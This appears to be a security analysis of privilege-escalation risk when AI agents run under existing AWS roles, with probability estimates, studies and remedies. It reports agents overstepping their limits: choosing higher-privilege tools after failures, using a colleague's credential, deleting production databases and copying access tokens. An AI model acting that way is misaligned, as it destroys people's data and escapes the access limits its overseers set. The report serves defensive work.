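| A developer's session | 35% of people on AWS have critical permissions, in one of two conflicting Tenable charts from 2024 | Which of them lend their session to an agent |
| A machine's role | 2.8% of AWS machines can escalate (Datadog, 2024) | Which machines run agents |
| A cluster node's role | 10% of EKS clusters have a risky node role (Datadog, 2024) | How many of these roles allow escalation |
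| A pipeline's role | None | Everything |
| A role created for it | 18% of organisations have overprivileged roles open to AWS's AI services (Tenable, 2026) | Whether an agent uses them |
| A vendor's role | 10% of integrations are dangerously overprivileged (Datadog, 2024) | How many allow a takeover |

The gap in the data matters most for pipelines, because they need strong permissions to do their job. Datadog wrote in 2026 that pipelines "usually hold broad deploy permissions", but it measured only how they sign in. Among organisations that use GitHub Actions with AWS, 54 percent relied entirely on short-lived credentials. Short-lived credentials are harder to steal and reuse, but until they expire they allow the same actions as long-lived ones.

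A new role isn't necessarily a narrow one either, as Unit 42 found for AgentCore's default roles.

THE Journal's *CSA Names Identity, AI Top Cloud Threats* (2026) reports that 507 security professionals ranked identity and access management, a category that includes AI agents, first among 23 cloud security issues, but opinion surveys like this one don't fill these gaps.

### An estimate for 25 agents

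Suppose a company placed 25 agents on 25 machines drawn at random from Datadog's 2024 sample, in which Datadog found that 2.8 percent could escalate to administrator. By the formula used earlier for organisations, the chance that at least one agent could do so is

1 − 0.972²⁵ ≈ 51%

On average, 0.7 of the 25 agents would be able to escalate. At the 2023 escalation rate of 7.2 percent, the chance that at least one could escalate would be 85 percent instead of 51 percent. The chance that at least one would have administrator access from the start is below 22 percent, since fewer than 1 percent of machines had it. The chance that at least one of the machines would be overprivileged in Datadog's wider sense, which includes excessive data access, is 99 percent.

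In practice, a company runs agents on its own machines, many of which share roles. If the 25 machines ran under five roles, with five machines each, the chance that at least one agent could escalate its privileges would be only 13 percent. But if one role did allow escalation, all five agents using it could escalate. The average number of agents able to escalate would still be 0.7, so sharing roles makes escalation less likely but lets more agents escalate when it is possible.

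Companies are also more likely to put agents on machines where there is a lot to do, such as those that deploy software or manage databases, and these machines tend to have stronger roles. But some agents get new roles, and guardrails block some escalations. The table shows how far these conditions could move the estimate. The 35 percent comes from the Tenable chart, and the other numbers are illustrative.

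| Change to the estimate | Chance that at least one of 25 agents can escalate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Agents' machines are twice as likely to allow escalation | 76% |
| Five agents use developers' sessions, and 35% of those sessions allow escalation | 93% |
| Guardrails, or the lack of a powerful role to pass, stop half of the escalations | 30% |
| Fifteen agents get new roles that don't allow escalation | 25% |

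Developers' sessions have the largest effect. Even if each of those five sessions had only a 10 percent chance of allowing escalation, the total would be 67 percent. A company that has cut the permissions in its machines' roles can therefore undo much of the benefit by letting coding assistants use a few developers' access.

The 51 percent is the chance that an agent has permissions it could use to become an administrator. It doesn't measure how likely the agent is to use them.

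### Permissions that nobody has used

Microsoft found that identities use only 1 or 2 percent of the permissions they hold. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, note that excess authority persists because its holders rarely use it. A company may reasonably have decided to put off removing a permission that nobody has used in five years.

That reasoning depends on who holds the permission. An ordinary program won't use a permission its code doesn't call for unless someone changes the program or breaks into it. A person may leave a permission unused out of habit or because they know what using it would do. An agent has no fixed list of calls and may use any permission in its role to finish a task. In an example from AWS, an agent that analyses storage costs wrongly concludes that production data is unused and deletes it to save money.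 Its role could have had no recorded deletions before then.

Several 2026 studies tested how often agents use more privilege than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which was enough to complete it. The researchers sometimes made the low-privilege tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. In more than 30 percent of their tasks, six of the models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10 percent.

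About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's unnecessary choices of a higher-privilege tool came after a failure. It made 5 of these choices immediately, 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of such choices, including 46 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2. These results are worrying for cloud work, where refused requests and timeouts are routine. However, the benchmark builds in failures, so its rates are probably higher than they would be on tasks that go smoothly.

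*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents went beyond the harmless tasks they were given. In one case, an agent asked to clean up a folder also deleted the only copy of the production credentials. Across about 7,500 runs, the overreach rate was 5.4 to 27.7 percent in three products that let agents proceed freely, but only 0.2 to 4.5 percent in a fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5 percent on its own set of tasks. Both sets contain scenarios chosen or built to bring out this behaviour, so these rates do not apply to everyday use.

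The best evidence on the other side comes from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo continued 100 real coding sessions with another model playing the user, using three recent models and three test situations for a total of 900 tests. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overreach on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score.

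In one of the situations, the agent's own credential stopped working while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 percent of sessions. This is rare, but agents repeat work far more often than people do. If an agent met the same situation 50 times, the probability of it using the wrong credential at least once would be about 40 percent at the lowest rate and 95 percent at the highest. The behaviour being tested appeared in 1 to 94 percent of sessions, depending on the situation.

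These experiments don't measure privilege escalation in a live cloud account. The closest evidence is a remark in Datadog's 2026 edition that autonomous agents can now chain ordinary weaknesses, including overly broad credentials, into intrusions lasting several days. Agents can evidently find such paths when they attack a system. It is unknown how often one would follow an escalation path during ordinary work, but the experiments give good reason not to assume that it would never happen.

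### What has happened in practice

In 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It then used another access token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and the backups.

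According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, the agent found the token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions. Railway has confirmed that its API deleted volumes immediately with no undo period, while its website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. It recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the API. The agent's widely quoted "confession" adds little, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

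At PocketOS, an agent gained permissions that nobody meant to give it. A count of escalation-capable roles would not have revealed this risk, because the agent got the permissions through a token in a file. The same could happen in AWS if an agent with a harmless role can read a file that contains an administrator's key.

The best-known case involving AWS itself is less clear. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage the previous December. Amazon confirms a brief interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blames "a misconfigured role" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says it received no customer enquiries about the interruption.

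CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that Kiro chose to delete and re-create an environment. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* gives the outage's reported length as 13 hours. Amazon has confirmed neither detail, and it calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, Amazon told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so Amazon seems to accept that an AI tool played some part.

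Amazon's explanation is hardly reassuring for a company that wants to give agents existing roles. Amazon says the cause was a misconfigured role, so even the company that designed the permission system can make this mistake. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

Other documented cases include fewer details about permissions. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025. Lim and Neo quote OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job running. These few incidents can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble or how many companies didn't disclose accidents.

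### Checking a role before an agent gets it

The 2.8 percent figure is useful to an outsider who can't inspect an account, but the owner can check whether a particular role allows escalation. A role that can create an administrator is just as dangerous even though 97 percent of other machines have safer roles. A company should therefore check each existing role for escalation paths before giving it to an agent.

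A machine that passes a simple test may still be able to escalate. If Datadog's list-based test missed a third of the machines that could escalate, as assumed earlier, the true share in 2024 would be 4.2 percent, and 1.4 percent of the machines that passed could still escalate. If 25 agents were placed only on machines that had passed, there would be a 30 percent chance that at least one could escalate. The assumption is rough, but the result shows why the check should also follow chains of roles.

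For the same reason, the check should include every role the agent could pass to a service or assume itself, and any keys and passwords it could read. A policy's name is not a reliable indication of what it allows, as AWSMarketplaceFullAccess showed. Tools such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which Tafani-Dereeper recommends for comparing granted permissions with those in use, are good for finding permissions to remove. But the usage records reflect what the role's previous user needed, and the agent's work may be different.

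The remedies depend on how much control the company has over the agent. If the company wrote the agent's code, the code can request temporary credentials with a session policy, an extra policy that narrows a role for one session. An agent that only needs to look things up could use a broad role with ReadOnlyAccess as the session policy, and AWS would deny any changes. But the code must keep the original role's credentials out of the agent's reach, or the agent could request new ones without the session policy.

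With a ready-made coding assistant, the company can't add session policies while the assistant runs. AWS recommends that the company create narrower roles for agents and use permissions boundaries to cap what they can do. AWS's managed MCP servers also label their requests, so a policy can deny agents an action that people are allowed to take. AWS points out that the label is missing if the agent performs the same action from the command line, but a boundary on the role applies in both cases.

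Instructions to the agent help less. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools with their privilege reduced unnecessary choices in every model that made them at a measurable rate, especially when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. But Yang and colleagues found that instructions alone gave only limited protection after failures. People asked to approve an agent's requests may also stop reading them closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93 percent of its coding agent's requests.

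### Is an agent any different from another program?

A reasonable objection is that all of this applies to any program or employee. Amazon made this point about its outage, and Mondaq argues that in the PocketOS case, no technical employee or contractor should have had that token's permissions either. An intruder who takes over an ordinary program can use every permission in its role, so companies should have removed excess permissions from these roles long before AI agents came into use.

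The objection is right about the remedy and about how bad the worst case is, but an agent can bring about the worst case differently. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code, list every request it makes and conclude that the dangerous permissions will go unused unless somebody breaks in. AWS argues that reviewing an agent the same way shows which tools it has, but not which it will use or on what. An agent can use a dangerous permission because of a misunderstanding, a failed request or a malicious instruction in a document it reads, without anyone having taken over the machine.

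Ordinary programs can also delete the wrong data because of a bug, and Lim and Neo's results suggest that recent models usually stay within their task. The risk an agent adds also depends on its tools. If its tools can send only two fixed kinds of request, most of its role's permissions go unused, as they would with an ordinary program, unless someone tampers with the tools. If it can run its own commands, it can try every action its role allows.
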